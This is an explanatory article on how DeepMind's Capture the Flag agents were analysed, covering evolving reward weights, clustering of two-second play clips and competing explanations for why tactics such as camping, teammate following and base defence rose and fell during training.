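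Populations that learned with fixed rewards survived more than 50% longer, but all of them still died out. When the reward weights could also change, the weight on coins fell to about 0.03 or 0.04 in the populations that survived, and the Ents left many coins on the ground.

Bailey also varied the coins' effects. When coins gave energy and improved the chance of reproducing, their reward weight rose to its maximum of 1 and all twelve populations survived. When coins were mildly poisonous and their supply grew slowly, the weight fell to about 0.01 and nine of twelve populations survived. When the poison was stronger and the supply grew faster, all twelve populations died out before their rewards could adjust. In another test, Ents that had never seen coins started with a coin reward weight of almost zero. They learned to collect beneficial coins and continued to ignore worthless ones.

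These results show that learning a new policy under old rewards can be too slow when conditions change. The old rewards did not necessarily make survival impossible, because early death carried a penalty, and an Ent that collected fewer coins but lived longer could have earned more even under the original weights. Bailey suggested that the Ents might have learned such behaviour with many more attempts, but a population that died out could not try again. The FTW agents had a much easier task because they could play another match after a loss, and the system replaced weak agents with copies of stronger ones.

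The two systems also differ in what could raise a reward's weight. An Ent that collected an unusual amount of one reward passed on a higher weight for it, so in principle the weights could keep rising. Bailey looked for this under constant conditions and found no systematic increase, possibly because Ents that spent too much time on one activity neglected others they needed to survive. Collecting more internal reward did not itself help an FTW agent get selected, because the system selected agents by their match results.

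Bailey warned against inferring a population's real goals from its reward weights. If the reward for eating rises, food may be what the population needs most, or heavy eating may help because it drives out a species that competes for space. The FTW agents' larger reward for tagging is just as hard to interpret. Even tagging an opponent who has no flag can guard the home base, protect a teammate or clear the way into the opponents' base, and the same weight applies to all three.

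## How the researchers detected and counted tactics

Jaderberg and colleagues also analysed what the agents did in matches, because an agent's reward weights do not show its tactics. They cut recordings of play into two-second clips, used a program to group similar clips, and counted how many clips from each group an agent produced.

The idea came from research on mice. For *Mapping Sub-Second Structure in Mouse Behavior* (2015), Wiltschko, Johnson and colleagues filmed mice from above with a depth camera and found that their movements consist of short, repeated units, such as a dart or a pause, most lasting 200 to 900 milliseconds. Their program found these units without a list of behaviours to look for, so it could find behaviours nobody had expected. DeepMind's method also works without a list of tactics, although the researchers chose what information about the game it uses.

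### Describing two seconds of play

For each step of a match, the researchers took the answers to 56 yes-or-no questions, called features, from the game's own record. For example, if an agent runs down a corridor for two seconds behind a teammate who has just taken the opponents' flag, that covers 30 steps.

| What the features describe | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Whether each of the other three players is near | 3 |
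| Whether each team's base and flag is near | 4 |
| Whether the agent, its teammate or an opponent has just captured, dropped, picked up or returned a flag | 12 |
| Whether the agent has just tagged someone or been tagged | 4 |
| Where the agent is: home base, opponents' base, corridor or empty room | 4 |
| Which other players are visible | 5 |
| Which other players are in the same room | 5 |
| Whether each base is visible | 4 |
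| Where each flag is, who has it and whether it is visible | 13 |
| Whether the agent is waiting to respawn | 2 |

In this example, the answers for "teammate visible", "in a corridor" and "teammate has the flag" are yes at all 30 steps. If an opponent comes round a corner at step 18, "no opponents visible" changes to no and "one opponent visible" changes to yes for the last 13 steps. The clip is recorded as a grid of 30 steps by 56 questions, which makes 1,680 answers.

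The features describe the match from one player's position, so the same two seconds give a different clip for the teammate carrying the flag. Distance is the length of the shortest route a player could take, so two players on opposite sides of a wall can count as far apart. The supplement to the preprint does not give the distance at which "near" becomes "far". The room categories suit the indoor mazes much better than the open outdoor maps, so the recordings probably come from indoor matches.

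Because the features come from the game, they include facts that the agent could not see, such as whether an opponent is close by behind a wall. They also leave out what the agent was trying to do. An agent running behind a flag carrier may be escorting it or heading home along the same corridor to guard the base, and the two can look identical over two seconds.

### Compressing a clip to 128 numbers

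Most of the 1,680 answers are redundant. An agent in a corridor usually stays there for several steps, and "teammate visible" is always the opposite of "teammate not visible". The researchers therefore used a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained to compress data and then reconstruct it.

The first network, the encoder, goes through the 30 steps in order and summarizes the clip as 128 numbers, each with a margin of uncertainty. The second network, the decoder, reconstructs the original grid from a random draw within those margins. In DeepMind's version, both are recurrent networks with 256 units.

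The standard training objective for a variational autoencoder is to minimise

loss = −E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))

Here x is the clip, z is the random draw, and q(z | x) is the range of draws the encoder allows for that clip. The first term is large when the decoder gives a low probability to the clip's actual answers. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's range is from a standard bell curve, N(0, I). Without this term, the encoder could shrink the ranges to nothing and scatter the clips anywhere, so clips that were close together need not be similar.

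Because the points are drawn at random, the decoder has to reconstruct roughly the same clip from any point within the margins, so points that are close together tend to represent similar play. A second clip of an agent following a flag carrier down a corridor should end up near the first, even if no opponent appears in it.

### Sorting the clips into 32 clusters

After training the autoencoder, the researchers took a sample of 400,000 clips and recorded the central value of each of the 128 numbers. This turned every clip into a single point in a space with 128 dimensions. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which represents the points as a set of overlapping clouds:

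p(z) = Σ π_k · N(z; μ_k, σ_k²), summed over k = 1 to 32

Each cloud k has a centre μ_k, a width σ_k in each of the 128 directions, and a share π_k of all the points. Fitting the model means finding the centres, widths and shares that make the 400,000 points most probable. The usual procedure starts with rough guesses, then alternates between estimating how likely each point is to belong to each cloud and moving and reshaping the clouds to fit those estimates.

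The fitted model gives the probability that a clip belongs to any particular cloud:

P(k | z) = π_k · N(z; μ_k, σ_k²) / Σ π_j · N(z; μ_j, σ_j²)

If the corridor clip has a 70% chance of belonging to cluster 5 and a 25% chance of belonging to cluster 12, it counts as one clip in cluster 5. A clip with a 51% chance would count the same, so the totals do not show how many clips were borderline.

The researchers fitted both models to a mixture of recordings from all the agents they analysed, so cluster 5 means the same thing for an early agent as for a late one. If they had clustered each agent's clips separately, they couldn't have reliably matched one agent's clusters with another's. But in a mixture, a tactic that accounts for only a few hundred of the sampled clips may not get its own cluster, because clusters contain 12,500 clips on average.

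The models produced only numbered clusters, and people named the ones they recognised, including opponent base camping, teammate following, defensive behaviour and home base camping. Other clusters contained more mundane behaviour, such as waiting to respawn or moving through empty rooms.

### From clips to a histogram

A five-minute match contains 4,500 steps, or 150 clips for each player. The researchers counted the clips in each of the 32 clusters to make a histogram, then averaged the histograms over many matches to get what they called the agent's behavioural fingerprint. If an average of 15 clips per match fall into one cluster, the agent spends about 30 seconds, or 10% of its time, on that behaviour.

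The counts therefore measure how long an agent spends on a tactic, not how often it starts using it. An agent that camps once for twenty seconds gets the same count as one that camps ten times for two seconds each. The counts also don't record the order of events. The preprint illustrates opponent base camping as a sequence of four steps, but a histogram would look the same if those steps happened in a different order.

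To compare two histograms, the researchers used the Hellinger distance. They first need to be expressed as shares that add up to 1. If p_i is the share of cluster i in one histogram and q_i its share in the other, the distance is

H(P, Q) = √( ½ · Σ (√p_i − √q_i)² )

The distance is 0 when the histograms are identical and 1 when they have no clusters in common. *Word Emdeddings through Hellinger PCA* (2013) uses it to compare words by the other words that appear near them, because it is simple and gives the same result in both directions. The manual for the data-analysis library *ELKI* (2019) describes a version of it as well suited to histograms. Definitions differ by a constant factor, as *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* notes, and without the ½ the maximum is √2. The preprint does not give a formula, but the factor does not affect which histogram is closest to a given one.

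Here is an invented example with only three tactics and 90 clips for each of two agents, A and B.

| Tactic | Agent A | Agent B | √p | √q | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camping | 40 clips | 10 clips | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Following | 40 clips | 40 clips | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Defence | 10 clips | 40 clips | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/9 |

The squared differences add up to 2/9. Half of that is 1/9, and its square root is 1/3, so the distance between A and B is 1/3.

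Suppose agent C has 40 camping clips, 10 following clips and 40 defence clips. Its distance from A is also 1/3, although C has cut back on following and B on camping. The Hellinger distance measures how much two styles of play differ, but we need the histograms to see which tactics account for the difference.

The square roots also make the distance sensitive to rare tactics, including new ones that an agent has just started to use. When a tactic's share grows from 0% to 4%, it adds 0.04 to the sum, but growth from 36% to 40% adds only about 0.001. However, the formula treats all clusters as equally different from one another, so time that moves from home base camping to defensive behaviour counts as much as time that moves to following a teammate.

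The researchers used this distance to find the stage of training at which the agents played most like people. Their 40 human participants each played two matches against scripted players and seven in mixed teams of people and agents. The supplement does not specify which of these matches the human histogram includes, so some of the difference between people and agents could come from facing different opponents.

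### Two copies of an agent against two scripted players

For each agent they analysed, the researchers recorded 1,000 matches in which two copies of the agent played against two scripted players called Bot 3. These opponents stayed the same at every stage of training, so they could not have caused changes in how often a tactic appeared.

These scripted players, or bots, follow fixed rules. Unlike the agents, they have full access to the map and the state of the game. The researchers set up five levels of difficulty. Bot 3 is the middle level, with attack skill, aiming skill and aggression all set to half their maximum values.

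Because the opponent was always Bot 3, a change in the counts has to come from the agent, apart from random variation between matches. In training matches, the researchers could not have told whether an agent defended more because it had changed or because the rest of the population had started to attack more. A sample of 1,000 matches, or about 83 hours of play, makes the random variation small. If the number of following clips typically varied by about 10 between matches, the average would still be accurate to within about 0.3 clips.

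But these counts do not measure how often an agent used a tactic in its training games, where its teammate was always a different agent and its opponents were learning too. An agent that often guards its flag against strong attackers may have little reason to do so against Bot 3. It could also follow a copy of itself more or less often than it follows other agents.

This problem probably grew during training. Early on, when the agents could barely find a flag, the Bot 3 opponents were difficult. By the end, FTW agents won practically every match against them on indoor maps, so the late recordings show easy games. If home base defence increases in these recordings, the agents were spending more time on it even when winning comfortably. The recordings cannot show how much they defended when a match was close.

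Agents may also face different situations even when their opponents are fixed. A stronger pair carries the opponents' flag more often, so each agent has more chances to follow a flag carrier. Suppose an early agent's teammate carries the flag for 20 clips per match, and the agent follows it in half of them. If a later agent's teammate carries the flag for 50 clips and the agent follows it in a fifth of them, both agents produce 10 following clips. The histogram shows no change, even though the later agent is much less likely to follow. Measuring how often an agent follows when its teammate has the flag would reveal the difference, but the supplement reports only the total time in each cluster.

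Spending less time waiting to respawn can increase an agent's other counts. An agent that waits for 30 of its 150 clips and spends a fifth of the rest on defence has 24 defence clips. If it gets tagged less and waits for only 10 clips, but still spends a fifth of the rest on defence, it has 28.

### Names, curves and teammates

A cluster's name summarises thousands of clips, some of which may not fit it. Jaderberg and colleagues described the clusters as interpretable, but the supplement does not report how many clips in the teammate-following cluster show following, or whether different people would have chosen the same names. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) cites the Capture the Flag analysis among its examples and notes that such work often relies on people to examine play and identify the groups.

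Omidshafiei and colleagues tested their clustering method on recordings that people had already labelled, taken from four stages of a hide-and-seek game. They mixed the recordings together and ran the method without the labels, and the resulting clusters matched the labels well. A similar test on Capture the Flag would have given more reason to trust the names given to the clusters in that game.

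The preprint plots curves over training for only three of the 32 clusters: opponent base camping, teammate following and home base defence. Bar charts in the supplement cover all 32, but only at selected points in training. The preprint does not explain how the researchers chose the three. They may have picked clusters that changed a lot or were easy to recognise, so the three curves cannot show whether tactics in general were settling down.

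One tactic can also be split across several clusters. The model might put following a teammate through corridors in one cluster and following one through rooms in another. If agents began taking different routes, the first cluster could shrink while the second grew, and a curve for the first alone would make it look as though they had stopped following teammates. To rule this out, the researchers would need to check whether similar clusters grew as the plotted one shrank.

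Averages can also hide how two teammates divide the work. If each agent averages 30 defence clips per match, both may defend for a fifth of every match, or one may defend for two fifths while the other always attacks, with the roles decided by who is nearer home. The features include whether the teammate is near or in the same room, so a cluster can capture part of what a pair is doing, but a histogram does not match one player's clips with the other's.

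Omidshafiei and colleagues designed their method to find patterns in both individual and joint behaviour. In one test, two agents earned a reward if both went to place A, or if one went to A and the other to B, but not if both went to B. Each agent had two habits, going to A or going to B, which could combine in four ways. The method found only the three that earned a reward. Separate counts for each agent would not have shown that the fourth was missing. DeepMind's claim that its agents learned to cooperate in a more complementary way is about this kind of joint pattern, so averages for individual agents are weak evidence for it.

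### Dependence on settings and on a single run

The clusters depend on the features the researchers chose. Of the 56 features, 25 describe flag events or the position and visibility of flags, so clips with different flag situations are likely to be far apart. No feature records where an agent is aiming, how it turns or which of several routes it takes, so two agents that differ only in these respects would have the same histogram.

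Wiltschko and colleagues tried to reduce this kind of bias by working from images of the mice instead of a list of features, but some bias remained. *Q&A: Understanding the composition of behavior*, an introduction to the mouse method, points out that a camera above the arena captures only the top two thirds of the animal's body, which limits what the program can treat as a unit of behaviour.

The number of clusters also affects the results. A Gaussian mixture model with 32 clusters will divide the clips into groups even if play changes gradually from one style to another. With 16 clusters, following and escorting in different parts of the map might merge, and with 64 they might split further. *Identifying Behavioral Structure from Deep Variational Embeddings of Animal Motion* shows a similar effect in MotionMapper, another program for grouping animal movements, where changing a user-chosen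 smoothing setting strongly affected how many clusters the program found.

The mouse researchers ran several checks that are missing from DeepMind's supplement. They used three separate analyses to establish how long the units of behaviour lasted, whereas DeepMind cut every match into two-second clips regardless of when a behaviour began or ended. The mouse researchers' program estimated the number of units from the data. They also compared several models on recordings not used for fitting, and a model that described each unit as a movement through a series of poses did better than a Gaussian mixture of poses. That result is not direct evidence against DeepMind's mixture model, which sorted whole clips that the autoencoder had already compressed.

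Wiltschko and colleagues also restarted the fitting from 15 random starting points and got very similar units each time. When they gave the program artificial data with no distinct units, it found no well-separated ones. DeepMind's supplement describes one analysis, with one set of features, one clip length and 32 clusters, and reports no repeated fits. A large rise or fall in a cluster is unlikely to come entirely from these choices, but a small one might.

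The supplement also does not report counts for repeated training runs. The researchers ran one series of experiments on indoor maps and another on outdoor maps, each including the full FTW agent, but they give only one set of behaviour counts. Omidshafiei and colleagues compared two training runs in the game with places A and B. One pair of agents settled on a joint behaviour and kept it, while the other pair repeatedly switched between two. In the second pair, one agent kept the same habit throughout and the other caused the switches. With only one set of counts for Capture the Flag, we cannot tell whether another training run would have produced the same sequence of tactics.

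It is also unclear how many of the thirty agents the curves represent. The preprint describes them as the behaviour of "the FTW agent", while DeepMind's updated post presents them as part of a population's progress. If the curves follow one agent, a sudden change could mean that the training system overwrote that agent with a copy of another. If they are averages, a fall in teammate following to half its peak could mean that every agent followed half as much, or that half of the agents had stopped.

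## Which tactics rose and fell, and what may have caused it

Jaderberg and colleagues charted three of the 32 behaviour clusters over the training run. The agents discovered opponent base camping early. Teammate following became very prominent midway through training and then mostly disappeared. The researchers write that home base defence "resurges" towards the end, which implies that the agents had defended earlier and then done so less.

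The paper's two descriptions of how teammate-following rose and fell differ slightly. In the main text, the agents discover and discard it midway through training, which suggests a short episode. In the chart's caption, it becomes prominent midway "before mostly disappearing", which allows for a slow decline during the second half. The difference matters because an abrupt fall would point to copying between agents, while a gradual one would point to learning.

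The trained agent still followed its teammate in at least one match, which the supplement uses to illustrate the clusters. In the same match, it also camped in the opponents' base and defended its own. The researchers described when camping appeared but not whether it later declined.

The early defence may have been accidental. Players start each match at their home base and return there whenever an opponent tags them, so an agent that moves at random or can't yet find its way out spends a lot of time near its own flag. The features used for clustering mostly record where players and flags are, and could group clips of such an agent with clips of one guarding its flag. If so, the agents first learned to leave home and later learned when to stay, rather than dropping a tactic and picking it up again. Watching the early clips could settle this, since a real defender should be tagging intruders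 and returning the flag.

### What else changed during training

The researchers tracked several other things over the same run.

| Stage of training | Tactics | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Camping appears | The agent learns about its own base, then the opponents' base; the reward weight on picking up the flag is large |
| 45,000 games | | Many neurons together carry the information that a teammate has the flag |
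| Midway | Following is very prominent | |
| About 200,000 games | | A single neuron signals that a teammate has the flag; play is closest to that of humans |
| Late | Following has mostly gone; defence increases | The penalty for opponents' captures and the reward for tagging have doubled; the agent mainly recalls the entrances to the bases |

To test what an agent's recurrent networks encoded about the match, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had the flag. They asked each question for five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, making 200 questions in all. For each one, they trained a simple classifier to predict the answer from the networks' activity, using 4.5 million game situations. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random "yes" situation above a random "no" situation, so guessing would score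 50%. The classifier for whether both flags were stray scored 91% with the FTW agent's networks and 70% with those of an agent trained by self-play.

The agent's knowledge of its own base came first, then knowledge of the opponents' base and of picking up the flag, and later knowledge of tagging and of its teammate's situation. This partly matches the order of the tactics, because an agent has to recognise the opponents' base to camp there and keep track of its teammate to follow it. It doesn't explain why defence peaked so late, even though the agent learned about its own base first. A classifier can also find information in the agent's network that the agent never uses to choose its actions.

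The researchers recorded 100 matches against the scripted Bot 3 players and looked for single neurons that tracked one fact about the game. A neuron qualified if comparing its activity with a single threshold gave the right answer in more than 97% of steps. At 45,000 training games, information about whether the teammate was holding the flag was spread over many neurons. By about 200,000 games, one neuron met the 97% threshold for it.

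This neuron may not be specific to teammate following, even though following was prominent at roughly the same stage. An agent needs to know that its teammate has the flag whether it escorts the teammate home or goes somewhere more useful. Researchers could test the connection by holding the neuron at a fixed value in snapshots from different stages and counting how often the agent follows. If the same signal triggered following at 200,000 games and something else at 450,000, the agent would have learned to respond differently to the same information.

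The places the agent recalled from its external memory also changed considerably. By the end of training, on 1,000 generated maps, it mostly read memories it had stored near its own base and just outside the opponents' base. In one match, the agent at first recalled the path it had just taken. Later, in almost the same situation, it recalled entering the opponents' base instead. The researchers presumed this made navigation more efficient on unfamiliar maps.

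The agent played most like humans after 200,000 games, as measured by the distance between their counts for all 32 clusters. It had already overtaken strong human players by then, and further training moved it away from the human style. The decline of following may explain some of this shift, since Jaderberg and colleagues list following among the agents' human-like behaviours in their updated post, but the distance alone can't confirm it.

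### Why only some agents camped

Opponent base camping appeared only in FTW agents with the temporal hierarchy. The hierarchy plausibly contributed, because its slow network favours behaviour that stays coherent over time, and a camper has to wait in place until there is a flag to take.

Something about the full agent made camping more likely, but the comparison doesn't identify which part, because the agents without the hierarchy differed in several ways. They had one recurrent network instead of two, so they also lacked the slow network's forecasts and the penalty for departing from them. They probably lacked the external memory too, because the supplement describes it as an addition to the two-network design. They were also worse at the game, and camping may help only once a teammate can reliably carry the first flag home.

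Stooke, Dalibard and colleagues (2020), in *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a different combination of slow and fast networks on Capture the Flag. Their slow network usually updated every 16 steps. Auxiliary training made three fast branches agree on what to do, although one saw only recent events and another relied on long-term memory. These agents performed better than a baseline with an ordinary recurrent network. If they also camped, the tactic would not depend on the FTW agent's particular design. Testing an FTW agent with its slow network but without its external memory would help separate the effects of those two parts.

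The hierarchy can't by itself explain when the other tactics rose and fell, because the agents had it throughout training. In the updated post, DeepMind's researchers attributed the decline of following to more complementary cooperation. In the preprint, they described the return of defence as "in line with" the larger penalty for opponents' captures. Other possible causes are better navigation, changes in the opponents, the spread of one successful line of agents and changed learning settings, but the researchers didn't propose these for the curves discussed here. They did attribute the agents' behaviours in general to both reinforcement learning and evolution across the population.

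### Dividing the work between teammates

The complementary cooperation explanation comes close to restating the decline in following, because two agents that stop following each other are by definition doing different things in different places. It explains the decline only if the new arrangement is better coordinated and the agents changed because of that advantage.

Some evidence suggests that the trained agents coordinated well. In matches without opponents, where pairs only had to fetch flags, Jaderberg and colleagues found that the full FTW agents used a coordination strategy that agents without the temporal hierarchy had not learned. The FTW pairs averaged 37 flags per match, 84% of the 44 averaged by pairs trained only on fetching. However, two agents that each navigate well can fetch many flags with little coordination. People who played in DeepMind's tournament also rated the agents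 as more collaborative than human participants, although people may rate a teammate highly just for winning.

Both results describe trained agents, so they don't show that coordination improved as following declined. Comparing snapshots from midway and late in training could test this. If teammates were learning to divide the work, they should have spent more time in different parts of the map in the later snapshots, and one should have been more likely to stay at its base when the other left.

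Suppose two teammates each spend 40% of a match at home. If they move independently, exactly one will be at home for 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the match. If they divide the work so that they are never at home together, that rises to 80%. Each agent's average is the same in both cases, so detecting the improvement requires counting what both are doing at the same moment. The recordings that the researchers used to count tactics include both teammates, so they would be enough for this.

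An experiment could test whether following a teammate had become a disadvantage. Researchers could copy agents from midway through training and from late in training, then train each copy a little further with a small extra reward for staying near a teammate who has the flag. If the late agents had found a better tactic, this reward should lower their win rate more than it lowers the midway agents'. If both win rates fall by about the same amount, following probably declined for some other reason.

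### Following a teammate who knows the way

Alternatively, the agents may have followed each other because they were bad at finding their way, and stopped when they improved. On a new map, a teammate who has reached the opponents' flag has already found part of the route between the bases. A lost agent can benefit from staying close to that teammate, but doesn't need to once it knows the route.

DeepMind researchers later saw this happen in a different task. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. The agent earned a point for each correct sphere and lost one for each mistake. A scripted expert that knew the order was present for part of the time, so the agent could follow it instead of guessing.

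To measure how much the agent depended on the expert, they compared its scores with the expert present throughout (A_full), absent throughout (A_solo), and present for only the first half (A_half). With E as the expert's own score, the measure is

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo) / E

An agent that can only follow the expert scores about E when the expert is present throughout, zero when the expert is absent, and half of E when the expert leaves halfway. Its CT is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route after the expert leaves gets a CT close to 1, and one that does equally well with or without the expert gets 0.

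In a small, empty world with four spheres, training went through four phases. At first the agent explored without much success. It then learned to follow the expert, and CT rose to 0.75. Next it learned to remember the order of the spheres, and CT approached 1. Finally it learned to find the order by trial and error, and CT fell back towards 0 while its score kept rising. By then it was faster than the expert, because the expert passed through the centre of every sphere when touching the edge was enough.

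Following the expert was a necessary step towards independence in this task. Agents trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres and scored nothing. In a version where the world grew larger as the agent improved, the agent kept depending on the expert. So a tactic can decline because an agent has learned enough from it to no longer need it, and making the task harder can keep the tactic in use.

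The comparison with Capture the Flag is limited because Bhoopchand and colleagues gave their agent a guide that always knew the answer, whereas an FTW agent's teammate was another learner of about the same skill. The FTW agents also had opponents, which gave them reasons to stay together unrelated to navigation. Still, the FTW agent's growing use of memories from the base entrances fits this explanation if those memories helped it navigate.

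If agents followed teammates because they navigated poorly, they should follow more at the start of a match, when the map is unfamiliar, and less once they have seen both bases. Researchers could check this in DeepMind's recordings without training more agents. Trained agents should also start following again on much larger mazes, or when researchers erase their external memory during a match. The complementary cooperation explanation gives no particular reason to expect this. But a larger maze also changes how long a flag carrier is exposed to attack, so the test would also need matches without opponents.

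### The penalty for captures and the return of defence

The researchers' explanation for defence makes sense, because an agent that loses more reward when its opponents score has more to gain from stopping them. Deliberately changing rewards does change tactics in similar games. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for groups of agents, includes a simpler version of Capture the Flag with two kinds of trained bots, only one of which received a special reward scheme. The scheme made those bots learn spawn camping, which means entering the opposing base and attacking players as soon as they appear.

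Agents can also learn to defend without a penalty for conceding. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a grid-based Capture the Flag game in which agents can learn to camp at their own base to protect their flag. It lists rewards for capturing a flag, picking one up, returning a stolen one and hitting an opponent who is carrying one, but no penalty for opponents' captures. A defender can earn the rewards for returning flags and hitting carriers, and the FTW agents also had positive weights for the corresponding events.

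The capture penalty is also an indirect reason to guard the home base, because it arrives only after the opponents have carried the flag from the agent's base to their own. If that takes twenty seconds, or 300 steps, the penalty is discounted to 0.99^300, or about 5% of its full value, at the moment of the pickup. Doubling the penalty from 1 to 2 therefore makes losing the flag only about 0.05 worse at that moment, whereas doubling the reward for tagging from 1 to 2 adds a full point as soon as the agent tags an opponent.

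The tagging reward also doubled, and it may have done more than the capture penalty to keep agents near the flag, where opponents are sure to come. The penalty for letting opponents pick up the flag would have an even more direct effect, since the agent receives it just as the defence fails, but the researchers did not include that weight in their chart. The capture penalty could still be the cause, since it may have been much larger than the other weights, but its rise alone is weak evidence for that.

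Defending and the penalty for captures could also have risen together without either causing the other. The system copied whole agents, so if a good defender happened to have a high penalty for captures, its copies would have spread both.

Researchers could test whether the larger capture penalty brought defence back by repeating the second half of training from the same snapshots, with the penalty frozen at its midway value and everything else free to change. If defence still returned, the larger penalty was not necessary. The researchers could then repeat the test with only the tagging reward frozen, and again with all thirteen reward weights frozen. The last test would show whether changing the rewards mattered at all, but not which change was responsible.

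### Opponents that had changed

The other players changed as much as the rewards did. Guarding the flag became worthwhile only once most opponents could find it and carry it home. So even with the same reward weights, agents could have learned to defend more often just because their opponents got better at attacking.

This hypothesis fits the return of defence better than the decline of following. Opponents who are better at tagging should make escorts more useful, so some other change must have outweighed this for following to decline. Perhaps opponents became good enough to tag both players, or stopped chasing carriers and attacked the unguarded base. Without a record of what the opponents were doing, it is easy to come up with an explanation for either outcome.

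The researchers counted tactics only in matches against Bot 3, so better opponents in training could have affected the counts only by teaching the agents habits that they carried into those matches. For example, an agent that had learned to expect strong attackers might keep guarding its flag against weak ones.

Researchers could separate the effects of opponents and rewards by training copies of one midway snapshot in four ways. Each copy would get either midway or late reward weights and would play against either midway or late snapshots, which would not learn. The agents would not copy one another during training. The researchers would then count each agent's tactics against Bot 3, as before.

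| Reward weights | Opponents | Defence if only the rewards matter | Defence if only the opponents matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | Midway | Stays low | Stays low |
| Late | Midway | Rises | Stays low |
| Midway | Late | Stays low | Rises |
| Late | Late | Rises | Rises |

If defence rose only when late rewards and late opponents were combined, both would be needed to explain the rise. The same experiment would work for the decline in following. Researchers could also reverse it by training late agents against opponents from midway through the run. If following became common again while the rewards stayed the same, the opponents would be the most likely cause. In every version, the agent's teammate should come from the same stage of training as the agent, because changing the teammate could affect following directly.

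### The spread of one line of agents

Tactics could also have changed because the system replaced some agents with copies of others. In 2017, Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two populations under population-based training (PBT), one learning to play Atari games and the other to generate images. In both, every agent at the end descended from a single agent at the start, although several branches had survived for a long time.

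The FTW run was also long enough for all thirty agents to end up descended from one original agent. If each copy replaced one random agent with a duplicate of another, this would take (30 − 1)² = 841 copies on average. With at least 1,000 games between changes, the thirty agents had up to about 13,500 opportunities to copy over the run, so one copy in every sixteen opportunities would be enough to reach that average. Favouring stronger agents would usually make one line take over sooner.

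Copying can also spread lucky discoveries. Jaderberg and colleagues noted in 2017 that when one agent happened to explore successfully, the system quickly passed its discovery on to others. In Capture the Flag, this could explain why following teammates rapidly became more common and then declined. One agent might have learned to escort flag carriers and won, and its copies might later have lost to agents from another lineage that played differently.

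*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) models population-based training (PBT) as continuous learning interrupted by jumps, when an agent copies the network of a fitter one. Under this model, a drop in how often agents follow teammates would come from copying if it happened at a jump, and from learning if it happened between jumps.

An invented example shows how to separate the effect of copying from the effect of learning. Suppose ten agents each produce 30 clips of following per match and another twenty each produce 6, for an average of 14. The system replaces five of the ten followers with copies of agents that rarely follow, which lowers the average to 10. The remaining five followers then learn to follow less and drop to 24 clips each, which lowers the average to 9. Copying accounts for four of the five clips lost from the average, and learning accounts for one.

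DeepMind could do this calculation if it kept enough snapshots, because it already has the family tree. *IMPALA* (2018), which introduced the distributed training method that the FTW system builds on, uses a related technique to draw a selected agent's learning curve, tracing its ancestry back through the copies. An FTW curve drawn this way would cover one continuous line of networks from the first game to the last. If following rose and fell along that line, learning must have played a part. The tactic had belonged to other agents that the system eventually replaced if the networks in that line never did much following.

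Even a clear jump wouldn't show what caused it. The winning line might have won because its agents didn't follow teammates, or because they were better at something unrelated, such as tagging. Researchers could test this by taking a follower from just before the jump and training it further without replacing it with a copy of another agent. If it stopped following anyway, replacement only sped up a change that was already under way.

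### Changes in the learning settings

The training system also evolved eight settings that controlled how the agents learned, alongside the reward weights. These included the learning rate, the penalty for departing from the slow network's forecast, the interval at which that network updated, and the entropy cost, which rewards an agent for varying its choices. When the entropy cost is low, an agent can settle on the actions that currently earn the most reward and rarely try anything else.

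A low entropy cost could make a tactic disappear. If following a teammate became slightly worse than attacking separately, an agent with a high entropy cost might still follow some of the time, while one with a low entropy cost would almost stop. Doulazmi and colleagues identify exploration settings and learning rates as particularly vulnerable to PBT's selection for quick gains. They call the result hyperparameter collapse and warn that, combined with a loss of variety among the agents, it can leave the whole population stuck.

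The FTW system also altered most settings in a way that gave them a slight tendency to fall, because an increase and a decrease together leave 96% of the original value. A setting with eleven increases and eleven decreases would end at 0.96^11, or about 64%, of where it started. *IMPALA* avoids this by multiplying by either 1.2 or 1/1.2, which cancel exactly. Selection could easily have outweighed such a small tendency in the FTW run, but because the tendency exists, a modest fall in a setting is not evidence that the fall helped.

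Changes in settings explain how fast tactics changed better than they explain which tactics rose or fell. A lower learning rate slows any change in an agent's behaviour. Less exploration should make rare tactics rarer, yet home base defence became more common at the end. If reduced exploration were the main cause, the agents should also have spent more of their time in fewer of the 32 clusters. The bar charts in the supplement could help to check this.

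The direct test is to continue training from a midway snapshot with all eight settings frozen and compare the result with a run in which they keep evolving. Researchers could also test the effects of copying settings and copying networks separately. Jaderberg and colleagues did this in 2017 with populations of 20 agents, each learning a task alone. In a laser-tag task, the population scored 87.5 when agents copied both networks and settings, 56.3 when they copied only networks, and 44.2 when they copied only settings. Agents that copied nothing scored 77.4, so either kind of copying lowered the score when used without the other. Turning off one part of the Capture the Flag system might therefore change the tactics in ways that have little to do with what that part did in the original run.

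### Repeating the run

These explanations could all be partly right, and some depend on one another. Better navigation makes attacks more dangerous, which gives agents a reason to defend, and defending may in turn favour a larger penalty for captures. Almost any two things that rise late in a single training run will be correlated, so the similar timing of defence and the penalty is a reason to investigate a connection but does not establish a cause.

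Repeating the training with different random starting values would at least show which parts of the sequence are regular. Three tactics can peak in six orders, so if all six were equally likely, the chance that three more runs would all repeat the original order is 1 in 216. A few runs could therefore be enough to show that the order was not due to chance. If teammate-following never appeared in some runs, or stayed common to the end, chance discoveries and the spread of one lineage of agents would become more plausible explanations.

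Repeated runs would also let researchers compare timing. If the penalty for captures causes defence, defence should return early in runs where the penalty rises early, and never before the penalty rises. This pattern would not be proof, because better opponents could make both happen earlier. Ruling that out would require changing the penalty while keeping the opponents fixed.

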